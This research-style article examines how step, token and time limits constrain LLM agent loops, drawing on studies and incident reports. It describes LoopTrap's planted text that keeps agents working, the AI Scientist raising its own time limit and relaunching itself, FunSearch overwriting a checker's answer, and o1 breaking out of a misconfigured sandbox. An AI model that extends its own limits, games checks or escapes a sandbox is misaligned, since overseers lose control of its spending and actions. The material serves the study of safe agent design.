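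The counters also expire, by default after an hour. If the hour runs from a session's first call, an agent with a cap of 25 could make 25 calls every hour, or 600 in a day. If each new call restarts the hour, the agent would have to go an hour without a call before its count reset. Either way, the default makes the cap closer to a rate limit than a limit on the whole session. An administrator can lengthen the period, which makes sense for any agent that runs overnight.

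### One number for easy and hard tasks

Someone has to choose a step limit before the task begins. Shrivastava (2026) argues in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* that a fixed limit can be too high for easy tasks and too low for hard ones. An agent may have a good answer to an easy task after one or two rounds but keep spending money until it reaches the limit, or it may reach the limit on a hard task before its answer is ready. A fixed limit can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't depend on what the agent has written.

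Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, complained that the agent stopped too soon, after 25 tool calls, and waited for them to press a button. In *How to Continue When 25 Tool Call Limit is Reached*, one user asked for a switch that would make it "automatically continue forever", and a user joked in another post about building a second Cursor to press the button. Someone replied with a prediction that a user would turn on such a setting and then complain that Cursor never stopped and kept charging. They suggested letting the agent continue automatically up to a clear maximum, which would still be a fixed limit, but a higher one.

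Another response is to calculate a turn limit for each task. The tool in Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create* gives an agent more turns for a more complex task, and gives a fast model more turns than a slow one for the same length of time. Developers can override the limit with an exact number, for instance to keep test runs comparable. This approach helps if the tool estimates complexity accurately, but it has to do so before the agent has looked at the problem, and a bug that seems to need a one-line fix may involve half the program.

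Shrivastava's own proposal is to stop when successive drafts no longer change in meaning. In the experiment, a Writer model drafts an answer to a question from a few retrieved passages, a Critic model comments on the draft, and the Writer revises it, for at most six rounds. After each draft, a small separate model turns the text into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The distance between draft *t* and the draft before it is

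```
d(t) = 1 − cos(e(t), e(t−1))
```

where e(t) is the embedding of draft *t*. The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. The loop stops when the distance stays below 0.06 twice in a row. Shrivastava requires two small changes because a single one may be chance.

One test question asked whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The first draft of the answer had 16 words and the second had 82. The distance between them was 0.144, so the loop continued. The third draft had 110 words, at a distance of 0.027, and the fourth had 162, at 0.007. The loop stopped there, two rounds before the fixed limit. The answer had nearly doubled in length since the second draft, but by this measure its meaning had barely changed.

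Shrivastava proved in a few lines that the loop always ends within the maximum number of rounds. The round number goes up by one each time, and the last clause of the stopping rule ends the loop when that number reaches the maximum, whatever the drafts contain. The guarantee therefore comes entirely from a fixed limit, the kind of rule the method is meant to improve on.

In an earlier version of the project, Shrivastava claimed that the revisions must converge on a single answer, but withdrew the claim because nothing guarantees that a language model's next revision will be smaller than its last. In the measurements, the distances between revisions did shrink on average, but every revision changed the answer less than the one before in only about 5% of cases.

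The savings were measured in a modest test of 60 questions, with a small open model playing both roles. The rule ended the loop after 3.9 rounds on average and used 38% fewer tokens than six full rounds. The same model also scored the answers, and the average score fell by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. That drop is well within the noise, but the test was too noisy to rule out a real loss of 0.02.

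Lower fixed limits worked better. A limit of three rounds saved 53% of the tokens with no measurable loss of quality, and a limit of one round saved 86% and produced the best average score of any practical rule. The result shows that six rounds were too many for these questions, not that comparing drafts is better than counting them. The questions came from HotpotQA, where the answers are mostly short and a model can often find them on the first attempt. Shrivastava acknowledges this and proposes long-form writing as the next test.

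More complex rules did no better. One version also asked a model to score every draft and stopped when the score no longer rose. It used 129% more tokens than six plain rounds, because scoring took more tokens than skipping rounds saved. Another version stopped only when the Critic approved a draft, and it ran for all six rounds on every question. Hou and colleagues identified this weakness in exits that depend on a model's output. Picking the best draft of each answer in hindsight would have raised the average score by 0.115, so a better draft often existed, but none of the rules could select it.

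Even if the method works well on longer tasks, it answers only half of the objection because the fixed maximum stays in place. The rule can end an easy task early but cannot give a hard one more steps. Similar text may also mean something different for an agent that works through tool calls. The rule could rightly stop an agent that repeats the same failing command, but it could also stop one that writes the same status line while it waits for a long test. An agent whose drafts keep changing, usefully or not, will run until it reaches the maximum.

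## Agent loops that ran without an effective limit

A step limit can't stop a loop whose repetitions it doesn't count. Programmers write such loops by accident, often as a few lines that retry a failed call, and the mistake can go unnoticed until a call fails in a way that keeps the loop running. In July 2026, Hou and colleagues published a search for these mistakes in 6,549 public agent projects. They call the fault an infinite agentic loop, meaning a path through the program that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents without an effective bound. A long loop counts as a fault only if repeating it uses resources or makes the stored text grow, and nothing in the code forces it to end.

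### How the scanner checks a limit

The researchers' scanner reads a project's code without running it. It first lists the loops, model calls, tool calls, exits and limits. Some loops are hard to spot because the framework creates them, as LangGraph does with its edges, so the researchers wrote rules for eight frameworks. The scanner then joins the listed items into a graph and finds each group of nodes in which the program can return to a node it has already visited.

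For each of these loops, the scanner identifies what determines whether the loop repeats, such as a model's output, a tool's result or an error. It then looks for a limit that applies to the whole repeating path, and it accepts a framework's default limit. A limit on only part of the path is not enough. For example, one agent might write answers while an evaluator sends back the bad ones. If the developer allows the writer 10 steps per run, each run ends, but the evaluator can keep rejecting answers forever, and each rejection starts another run of up to 10 steps.

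The scan produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, discarded the ones that looked harmless, which left 74. Two researchers reviewed each of these separately and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six loops had effective limits that the scanner could not trace, such as a default of three iterations or a counter outside the loop.

| Failure pattern | Failures | Share |
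|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 25.0% |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 23.5% |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 20.6% |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 | 13.2% |
| Messages that set the agent off again | 7 | 10.3% |
| Runs repeated by a runner, another agent or an evaluator | 5 | 7.4% |

### A retry loop with no last attempt

One of the retry failures is in LiteRAG, an open-source project in which a model writes a plan and a parser, a piece of ordinary code, turns the plan into a form the program can use. In outline, the planner works like this:

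```
success = False
while not success:
    while not success:
        reply = model(request)
        try:
            plan = parse(reply)
            success = True
        except:
            pass
    if plan is rejected:
        success = False
```

If the model leaves out a bracket, the parser raises an error. The program discards the error with "pass", so success stays False and the inner loop calls the model again. The next request can't include the discarded error, so the model may well make the same mistake. A reply that parses correctly ends the inner loop, but if the program then rejects the plan, it sets success back to False and the outer loop starts over.

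A single limit on attempts, counted across both loops, would work. Abandoning each plan after five attempts in the inner loop would not be enough if the outer loop could still request another plan, because each new plan would allow five more attempts.

Hou and colleagues found a similar fault in a virtual assistant that Nvidia published as a template for developers. When the model returns an empty reply, the program adds a message asking for a real one and calls the model again, with no limit on retries. The message history grows each time, so each retry costs more than the last. The whole loop runs inside one function, so a limit that counts steps as LangGraph does would miss the retries. The loop may still end once the history outgrows the context window and the model's provider refuses the request. LiteRAG's loop may not end this way, if its requests stay the same length.

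### Why the count is a lower bound

These projects probably contain more than 68 such faults. The scanner analyzes only Python code and supports only eight frameworks. It also cannot detect an agent that keeps taking different actions without making progress, because that doesn't show in the code. GPT-5.5 may also have discarded some real faults when it filtered the candidates. In two repeat scans with the same settings, it kept only 64 and 60 of the 68.

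To look for missed cases, the researchers had OpenAI's Codex and a plain language model examine the 264 projects that contained candidates. The two tools flagged 239 places the scanner had not reported, and reviewers confirmed seven as real. The researchers did not run this comparison on the other 6,285 projects.

Even so, the 47 projects make up only 0.7% of the total, and the researchers had already left out tutorials and isolated examples. If the true share were several times higher, most projects would still be free of the fault. The study also doesn't show that any of the 68 loops has ever run out of control. Reviewers confirmed them by reading code, which wouldn't show whether a spending cap on the developer's account with a model provider could stop them.

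### Two agents that kept replying

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of an endless exchange between running agents in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up agents with OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent available around the clock, and gave the agents email accounts, files and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

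The idea of testing for loops came from a false alarm. Some of the agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried four ways to produce a real loop.

In the first test, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked for about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped. In the second, the researcher asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch that same file, so that each check would cause a change. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition, reported "Setup Complete!" and ended its work. In the third, Ash and another agent, Flux, compared notes on their projects, and Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second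 copy of itself. The exchange ended on its own after about six minutes.

In the fourth and simplest test, the researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages, each time adding a comment and asking something new. The exchange continued for at least nine days. In that time the agents designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for, and Flux scheduled a recurring job with no end date to check for new messages from Ash.

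The relay ran for nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than 300 an hour. That is about as many as two to four of the three-call security checks in Anthropic's example. The tests show that such loops are possible, but four attempts on one pair of agents are too few to estimate how often they occur, and the relay was following the researcher's instructions.

A step limit on each run would probably not have ended the relay. Each reply was presumably a separate short run that ended when the agent answered, so the step counter would have restarted with every message. The messages looped through Discord, outside either agent's harness, and only a limit on the whole exchange would have covered that loop. A step limit has even less effect on the two scripts from the second test, because a shell script can keep running without any model calls. The limit counts the step that starts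 the script but nothing the script does afterwards.

### Loops that used up an allowance

Users of commercial coding agents have also described loops, in first-hand accounts that nobody else has checked. In *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, Doom666 describes asking Codex for a fairly small change to a website and going to bed. Codex repeatedly announced the changes it was going to make and then compacted its history. Sometimes it returned to work it had already finished. By morning it had been running for about nine hours, the user's weekly allowance had gone from 100% to 0%, and the change was still not done.

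The allowance was an enforced limit that capped the loss at one week's use, but it did not fix the cause. When the allowance reset, Doom666 resumed the task in the same chat and the same pattern began again, but this time the user was watching and stopped it. In a new chat within the same project, Codex made the change quickly. The user suspected that the old conversation had nearly filled the context window, so that compaction left too little room to work.

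Agents in the code editor Cursor can get stuck repeatedly summarizing their history, according to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Why do subagents get stuck in summary loops?* Cursor summarizes the history when it reaches a set percentage of the context window, but it cannot shorten some parts, such as the project's standing instructions. If the window is small and the instructions are long, the history may reach the threshold again after every small tool call, so the agent keeps summarizing and makes no progress. Another user in the thread reported stopping an agent by hand after it got stuck searching and used more than 100 million tokens.

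In August 2026 or later, a Cursor user filed a bug report titled *Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range*, complaining that the program would repeat identical tool calls with no cutoff. Cursor's pause after 25 tool calls, which had annoyed other users, would have interrupted this loop, though an impatient user might have pressed the button to continue.

In *Antigravity went into a loop and wasted all the tokens I bought*, a thread about Google's coding tool, one user reported losing almost all the extra credit they had bought. Another reported losing a week's tokens while the tool repeated "Done" until they clicked stop. In both cases, the most the user could lose was their remaining credit.

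### Unconfirmed stories of very large bills

Articles that promote spending controls report much larger losses, but none of the figures is well supported. In the best-known story, two of four LangChain agents researching market data reportedly asked each other for help and clarification for 11 days, at a cost of $47,000. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* traces the story to GetOnStack, which ran the agents. The account is first-hand, but as ZenML points out, GetOnStack gave it while promoting a product meant to prevent such failures.

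The weekly costs GetOnStack gave, $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, also come to only $25,658, about $21,000 less than the reported total. The rest may have come later or from something else, but the account doesn't explain it. A loop of this kind is plausible, since 14 of the 68 failures in the code study were conversations between agents without a turn limit, but the size of the bill remains unconfirmed.

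freeCodeCamp's *How to Build a Production Safe Agent Loop* repeats the story and adds another, in which Anthropic's Claude Code spent between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours in July 2025. The higher figure is about three times the lower one, so this looks like somebody's estimate rather than an invoice.

A third story is better sourced. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) attributes it to a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant, as covered by the news site Help Net Security. An agent at an unnamed financial company was reconciling entries in the company's accounts when it came to a corrupted empty value. The tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct it. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, the agent made more than 15,000 paid calls, cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

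That works out to more than four calls a second and up to $3.30 a call. A single agent that waits for each reply before its next step would have difficulty making calls that fast, so the total may include parallel calls or charges for other paid services. Outsiders can't check this without the company's name or its bill.

### Planted text that keeps an agent working

An attacker can also keep an agent looping after its task is finished by planting text where the agent will read it, such as a web page or shared document. The text leads the model to treat the task as incomplete, so it keeps calling tools. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this termination poisoning. It works because in most agents the model decides when the task is done, and it bases that decision on a history that includes the planted text.

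The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 60 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps of searching or calculation to answer. Software simulated the tools by generating plausible search results and pages, so a broken website could not lengthen a run. They compared the number of steps each task took with and without the planted text.

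Ten fixed kinds of attack text raised the number of steps agents took 2.33-fold on average. LoopTrap, a program that tests a model's weaknesses with a few easy questions, writes text to suit the model and the task, and revises it after each failure, raised the number 3.57-fold on average and 25-fold at most. Its average increase ranged from 2.49-fold for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.31-fold for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini had been one of the models more resistant to the fixed texts, at 1.74-fold, so resistance to those texts did not predict resistance to tailored ones.

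In one task, GPT-4o normally needed about 6 steps to find which two Southeast Asian capitals lie farthest apart. A generic planted text added only one step, because the model largely ignored it. With LoopTrap's text, which looked like part of the assignment, the agent went through six websites looking for a table of distances and took 24 steps to reach the same answer.

Tasks whose answers the model could check were more resistant. Text that claimed official authority raised the number of steps 3.58-fold on technology questions but only 1.68-fold on mathematics and logic. History questions were the most vulnerable, probably because there is always another source to consult. Each of these subjects had only eight or nine tasks, so the ranking could change with a larger set.

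LoopTrap had favourable conditions. It could attack each task for up to 20 rounds, with up to three attempts per round, and it analysed the agent's record after each failure. A real attacker would need a copy of the agent to practise on, or would have to use something closer to the fixed texts. Several of the models are also old by late 2026, and newer ones may react differently.

Xu and colleagues describe the result as unbounded computation, but the averages they report are long delays. They capped the number of steps in each trial but do not report the cap. If many runs reached it, the averages understate how long the agents would have continued. They propose two defences, a separate module that checks progress against objective criteria and a stricter separation between the developer's instructions and text that the agent finds. They tested neither and do not discuss step limits as a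 defence.

### How much a limit saves

A step limit restricts this attack. If a task normally takes *T* steps and the harness stops the run at *L*, planted text can multiply the steps by at most *L*/*T*. For the question about capitals, a limit of 25 would cap the increase at about fourfold. The attacked run took 24 steps, so it would have finished under the limit without raising an error. LangChain's current default for create_agent allows up to 4,999 model calls, so a six-call task could grow more than 800-fold.

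Short tasks are therefore the most exposed, because a developer who uses one limit for everything has to set it high enough for the long ones. The possible loss also depends on the price of a call. At the $3.30 in Churchill's story, 4,999 calls would cost about $16,500, while at 2 cents they would cost $100. A spending cap limits the loss whatever a call costs, but a single cap still suits some tasks better than others. A $100 cap keeps a $90 job close to its expected cost but lets a 10-cent job cost a thousand times too much.

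Neither kind of cap detects when an agent is stuck. Some users whose agents looped asked for a program that could, for instance by stopping an agent when it repeats the same steps. A check for identical tool calls is easy to write and would have caught the agent that kept rereading one part of a file, but it would have missed the relay between Ash and Flux, where each message was new. It would probably also have missed most of the search for distances, because the agent kept trying different websites. For loops like the relay, a developer still needs a cap on the total and has to accept in advance whatever an agent can spend before reaching it.

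## Agents that can see, extend or rewrite their own limit

A cap on the total holds only if the agent cannot raise it, and a coding agent may be able to because it edits files and runs commands. The best-known case of an agent changing its own limit involves the AI Scientist, a system that runs small machine learning research projects without human help, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in August 2024.

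### The AI Scientist's time limit

For each project, Sakana's AI Scientist uses a language model to propose an idea, test it by editing and running a program called experiment.py, and write up the results as a paper, for about $15. The model edits the code through Aider, a coding assistant. According to *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test of the system, Aider revises experiment.py up to five times per idea.

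Sakana gave the AI Scientist's experiments a two-hour time limit. When experiments ran over, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster, according to *The AI Scientist* (2024). *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such incidents, reproduces an edit that raised the limit from two hours to four. Two of the people who wrote it had also worked on the AI Scientist.

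In another run, the model added a line to the experiment file that made the program start itself again. Each copy started another, and the number of running processes grew until a person had to step in. In a third run, the system saved a copy of the network it was training after every update, which filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

Sakana described the first two incidents as the system "modifying and launching its own execution script", and wrote that the system did so to increase its chance of success. Some commentators took this as an early sign of an AI system seeking resources and copying itself, while others thought the incidents were much more ordinary.

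### An error message and a request for a fix

Jimmy Koppel, who had looked into the system in detail, thought Sakana gave the model too much credit. Aider works by showing a model an error and asking for a fix. If the error is that the program ran out of time, removing the time limit is an obvious fix. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, which quotes Koppel, adds that the programmers had not tried to stop the system from modifying its own code. The model's note on the edit fits this account. The model did not try to hide the change, and wrote that run 2 had timed out after 7,200 seconds and proposed increasing the limit or adding a way to handle timeouts.

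The model may also have edited a different file from the one Sakana's description suggests. In Sakana's released code, experiment.py contains the experiment, and Aider's job is to change it. A separate harness file, perform_experiments.py, requests the edits, runs the experiment and stops it when the time is up. The model has no access to that file. Programmers who compared the screenshots with this code noticed that the edit was to timing code of the kind found in experiment.py. The model probably changed a separate time limit in an earlier version of the experiment. If so, it edited the file that Sakana had asked it to edit. The released instructions do not mention the time limit or forbid changing it.

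This is still partly guesswork, because the released logs do not include the runs in the screenshots, and the earlier version may have contained a warning that the later one lacks.

The relaunch has a similar explanation. The instructions stated that "we will run the command" for the experiment after each change, and that the model's proposed change must use this command format. The second requirement reads much like an order to include the command. The model's own note described the added line as a way to start the next experiment automatically after the current one finished.

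The independent test also makes clever scheming look unlikely. The system failed to carry out five of twelve ideas because of coding errors it could not fix, and it often cycled through flawed versions of the same code. Its edits were small. Aider added an average of 529 characters to a 6,260-character template in the first round and 21 in the fifth. The agent was most likely patching whatever error it had just received. These results are weak evidence about newer systems, and Sakana AI reports that an improved version has since produced a paper that passed peer review.

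The accounts differ on how well Sakana had isolated the system. *The AI Scientist* reports "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning that little restricted what the code could access, while the 2026 retelling refers to a "controlled sandbox". The earlier account is more believable because it also recommends strict sandboxing as the remedy.

### Where to keep the limit

If Koppel is right, the agent had no meaningful desire for more time, and telling it in the instructions that the limit was fixed would probably have prevented the edit. If the agent instead treated the limit as an obstacle to finishing the paper, that instruction might not be enough, because a more capable agent could look for another way around the limit. In either case, the counter should be outside every file and process that the agent's code can alter. The time limit inside experiment.py was only advisory, whatever Sakana intended,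 because the agent had permission to rewrite it.

Moving the limit to another file may not be enough either. Dharna and colleagues also describe FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told them that FunSearch had found where the checking code stored the correct answer in memory and replaced it with one that was easier to match. Code written by an agent could change a step counter in the same way if both ran in the same process.

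A sandbox can have gaps too. Before releasing o1 in 2024, OpenAI asked the model to break into a protected file, but a mistake in the test setup had put the file out of reach. Astral Codex Ten recounts that the model got into a misconfigured part of the system and created a new sandbox with the files it needed. OpenAI, which had asked for a break-in, called the behaviour benign. But a harness that relied on the same sandbox to protect its counters would have been vulnerable.

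The relaunched copies are a different problem, because the limit's value did not change. A harness that times one process can stop that process and leave the copies running. The time limit has to apply to the whole container, an isolated environment that the harness can shut down along with everything in it. *The AI Scientist* recommends containers, along with limits on storage and internet access.

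Some experiments do need more time, and a limit the agent can't adjust will stop those too. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), which describes AI agents that run studies with human participants, the coding agent sets its own timeout, up to an enforced maximum. It can respond to a timeout error by allowing more time, as the AI Scientist did, but not beyond that maximum.

### A budget that no agent mentioned

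Most agents cannot rewrite their limits, but a developer can show them the limit and let them ask for a higher one. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* (August 2026) reports the company's attempt to do this. Ramp sells spending controls to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

Ramp ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software, in a minimal harness whose only tool was a command line. Each run had a budget of 50,000 tokens. If the agent used them all, the run ended unfinished unless it got approval to continue to the end.

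Ramp first added a counter to the prompt showing the tokens used and remaining, with a warning that exceeding the budget meant failing the task. No agent mentioned the budget in over 14,000 messages from several model families. Telling the agent that its grade would fall as it used more tokens made no difference either. Ramp then added a tool for requesting a larger budget, but the agent never used it in over 5,000 turns (calls to the model).

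An agent could take a budget into account without mentioning it, so the missing references don't prove that agents ignored the budget. Ramp also reports that success rates, average spending and the number of turns did not meaningfully change, which is better evidence, but it gives no figures.

Next, Ramp made the agent decide whether to approve its own extension when it reached the limit. When approval was the default and the agent had to specify a denial, it approved the extension 97% of the time. The rate fell to 79% when the prompt presented approval and denial as equal options. The wording affected the agent's decisions even though it had no bearing on whether a half-finished repair deserved more money.

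The agent also had little reason to refuse, because its instructions were to fix the bug and refusing guaranteed failure. Its approval therefore gives almost no information about the state of the work, which is a problem for anyone who planned to rely on it. It is also not evidence that the agent values tokens for their own sake.

### Asking another model

Ramp then gave the decision to a second model, the controller. The controller received the task and a snapshot of the work, including the tokens used, files changed, tests run and commands executed, but not the agent's own assessment. The test used 100 runs that had reached the limit, half of which would succeed with more tokens.

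The controller scored 1 for approving a run that would succeed, 0 for approving one that would fail, and ½ for any denial. If the chance of success is *p*, approving has an expected score of *p*, so the controller should approve only when *p* is above ½. Always approving, or always denying, would be right in 50 of the 100 cases. Ramp also tried adding a colleague's recommendation, which was either always right or always wrong.

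| Controller | Correct with the snapshot alone | Correct with bad advice | Correct with good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 20% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 6% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 34% | 90% |

With the snapshot alone, only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did clearly better than guessing, since random guesses would often score five points above or below 50% on a test of this size. When Ramp supplied the actual probability of success for each task, all six models decided every case correctly. The models could apply the rule but could not estimate *p* from the state of the work.

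Ramp's accuracy figures for the two halves of the test imply that four of the six models each approved between 53 and 59 of the 100 runs. These models wrongly stopped many good runs as well as extending bad ones. Ramp attributes the errors to optimism and writes that the four models approved almost every case, but its figures do not support this.

Ramp concludes that spending control belongs outside the agent. The AI Scientist's edits support the same conclusion, and they come from a source with no commercial interest in it. But a second language model seems poorly suited to controlling spending, at least with the information Ramp's controllers had. One sentence of bad advice made five of the six controllers perform much worse than a coin flip. If the agent can write text that the controller reads, such as a code comment claiming that the repair is nearly done, it may be able to mislead the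 controller in the same way, though Ramp did not test this.

### Agents that did respond to a budget

Other researchers have found that telling an agent its budget does help. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents separate budgets for web searches and page visits, and had them answer questions that take a lot of searching. After each tool result, a short message showed how many calls the agent had used and how many remained. The first message also advised the agent how to use the tools at different levels of remaining budget.

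Gemini 2.5 Pro, when allowed 100 calls per tool and given no messages, made about 14 searches per question on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, and got 12.6% right. It usually stopped because it believed it had an answer or was stuck. With the messages, its accuracy rose to 14.6%. The gain is small compared with the variation between runs, but two other models also improved, both on BrowseComp and on two other sets of questions.

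With a smaller allowance of 10 calls per tool, the messages raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%. This was about what the agent had achieved with 100 calls and no messages, and it cost 31.3% less. But under the 10-call allowance, the messages also raised the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents per question, because they led the agent to use more of its allowance. A developer who displays a budget to save money may therefore end up spending more.

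*Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses warnings to make an agent finish. The agent answers questions about long videos by calling tools that find scenes, read on-screen text or transcribe speech. The harness enforces a limit of 125 steps per run by its own count, or about 42 tool calls. It inserts a notice when the agent has used 65% of the limit, a warning at 80% and a final warning at 90%. Each message gives the number of calls left and instructions to stop rechecking the same things, settle conflicting evidence by majority and commit to an answer.

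The researchers tested this on 217 questions for which another model had given no answer. Without the warnings, 32 runs (14.7%) ended with no answer. With the warnings, every run produced an answer, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 43.8%, and average token use fell by about 12%. Given the size of the test, the gain in accuracy could be from 2 to 15 points.

The warnings may not be the only cause of the improvement. The same software also disables the tools near the limit and forces a final answer, which should prevent unanswered runs even without a warning. Yet 29 of the 32 failed runs in the comparison had exhausted their budget, so the researchers may have turned off both features together. With the warnings on, lowering the limit from 125 steps to 75 reduced accuracy by about two points, well within the margin of error.

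In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell how much budget they need. They recorded runs by five models on four kinds of task, including SWE-bench bugs and a warehouse simulation. They then replayed each run one step at a time to the model that produced it, and at each step asked the model to either give a range for the budget it still needed or declare the task impossible.

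All five models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it, on all four tasks. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and warned of failure only in the last fifth. Success at a task did not reliably predict how well a model estimated the budget it needed. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most SWE-bench bugs, but GPT-5.2 Instant gave the most accurate ranges, which still contained the true amount only 44% of the time.

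These estimates were late and unreliable but still useful. Stopping a run when the model declared the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while reducing the share of successful runs by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training raised a small model's accuracy on the yes-or-no judgement from 25.5% to about 90%. It helped less with the ranges, which contained the true figure at most 47% of the time. Ramp's agents may therefore lack a skill that developers could train, at least in part.

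### Why the results differ

Ramp cites Liu and colleagues as evidence that budgets work only when combined with external tracking and planning systems. Liu and colleagues built such a planning system, but their plain messages improved accuracy without it. The disagreement more likely arises because the agents could do different things with the information.

An agent answering a question can stop at almost any point and give its best guess, so it can still make use of a warning at 65% of the limit, but a coding agent with half a repair has nothing worth submitting. Ramp's counter showed the coding agent that tokens were running out but didn't suggest a way to finish with fewer tokens, whereas the successful messages came with advice. The units also differ, because an agent chooses each web search and can ration ten of them, but it can't directly control how many tokens the rest of a repair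 will take. The BAGEN results suggest that it would underestimate that number.

The researchers also had different goals. Ramp wanted its agent to spend less, Liu and colleagues wanted theirs to answer more questions correctly, and Yang and colleagues wanted an answer before time ran out. Nobody has varied the advice, the unit and the type of task one at a time with the same model, so it is unclear which matters most. Giving Ramp's coding agent the video agent's warnings would be a cheap test to run and would help show which does.

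In all three experiments with live budgets, the harness enforced a limit and determined when the run ended. Showing the agent its budget either affected how well it used its allowance or had no effect.

### Asking a person to continue

In many coding products, the harness stops the agent at the limit and a person decides whether it continues. A user reported in *Get rid of agent limit* that an early version of Cursor's agent stopped after 10 tool calls. It showed a message that called the feature experimental and told users to ask the agent to continue if they needed more. Cursor later raised the limit to 25. A reply in *Increase the 25 tool calls limit*, apparently from the company, gives a limit of 200 under its new Pro pricing. For a task of 200 tool calls, the user would have to approve 19 continuations with a limit of 10, 7 with a limit of 25 and none with a limit of 200.

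Other products have similar pauses. Microsoft's editor VS Code has a setting, chat.agent.maxRequests, for the maximum number of requests an agent can make. Dyad, a program for building apps, raised its limit from 25 steps to 50 in March 2026 and told users to send "continue" when the agent paused. The change, *fix* (wwwillchen-bot, 2026), came from an account whose name suggests that a coding agent wrote it. A person then accepted it into the program, which is an orderly way for an agent to raise a limit if that person reads the change.

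Cursor users who disliked the pause could resume the work by replying "continue". In *Get rid of agent limit*, one user described constantly telling the agent that the limit no longer applied and that it must never stop. This didn't work because the counter was in the harness, where instructions to the model couldn't change it.

The pause also affected billing. In *Increase the 25 tool calls limit*, a user pointed out that Cursor counted 25 tool calls as one request against a limited allowance, so each continuation used another request. The user could continue immediately and saw no sense in defending the pause as a way to control costs.

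When a product prompts users too often, people automate the response. One Cursor user joked about building a second program to press the button, and somebody has published a script that looks for the pause message on the screen and clicks "resume". The harness still enforces the limit of 25, but a person no longer decides whether the agent continues.

Companies have built similar shortcuts into their products. VS Code can ask for permission before an agent acts, which is a separate check from the pause after a set number of requests. A February release let users of GitHub's Copilot agent in VS Code switch off these permission requests by typing /autoApprove or /yolo in the chat (GitHub, 2026). GitHub recommended combining this with a sandbox for terminal commands. In April 2026 it announced a preview of Autopilot, a permission level at which agents approve their own actions, retry after errors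 and keep working until the task is complete. Users choose the level for each session, so a person still makes one decision, but before the agent has done anything.

On the data platform Databricks, a long task can stop between steps and send a request to continue that includes the number of steps completed so far. The program that started the agent resumes the task by sending back a matching reply. A developer could show the request to a person first, but this isn't required. The feature mainly keeps long tasks from exceeding the connection's time limit.

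No company appears to have published how often people continue when an agent pauses. The forum posts come from users annoyed enough to write, so they show that some people routinely continue, but not how many. Even a continuation rate of 99% could be reasonable if nearly all the paused agents were doing useful work. A more useful measure would be how often people stop a stuck agent rather than let it continue.

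Ramp's results give some reason to doubt quick decisions, though they concern models, not people. Most of its controllers could not identify from a summary of the work which runs should get more tokens. A user who sees only a message and a button has even less information than the controllers had, but one who reads what the agent has been doing may well notice that it has opened the same file ten times.

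Waiting for a limit to reset used to give people another chance to check the work, which is how the Codex user caught the nine-hour loop the second time. In August 2026, Anthropic added an option to its Claude Code desktop app that automatically resumes interrupted work when a session's usage limit resets (Anthropic, 2026). The user has to select the option and leave the session open, and the app does not offer it for the weekly limit, so an unattended loop still cannot use more than a week's allowance. In some products, a main agent can also decide to resume a subagent that has reached its turn limit.

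## Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw: limits on agents that start other agents

The coding agents of 2026 can start other agents, so limiting each agent's turns (here, calls to the model) no longer limits the work that one request can cause. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw therefore also limit the number of layers in the tree of agents a request creates, the number of agents that run at once, or the amount the whole tree may spend.

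### Why agents start subagents

Agents start other agents mainly to save space in the context window. An agent that looks for one function in a large program may read dozens of files it will never need again, and all that text stays in its history. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends giving such a search to a subagent, which reads the files in its own context window and returns only a summary. OpenAI gives the same reason for using subagents in Codex. As a chat fills with logs and search results, useful information gets buried and the model performs worse. Codex can split the analysis of a document of several million tokens into smaller questions for subagents, which return only the main points.

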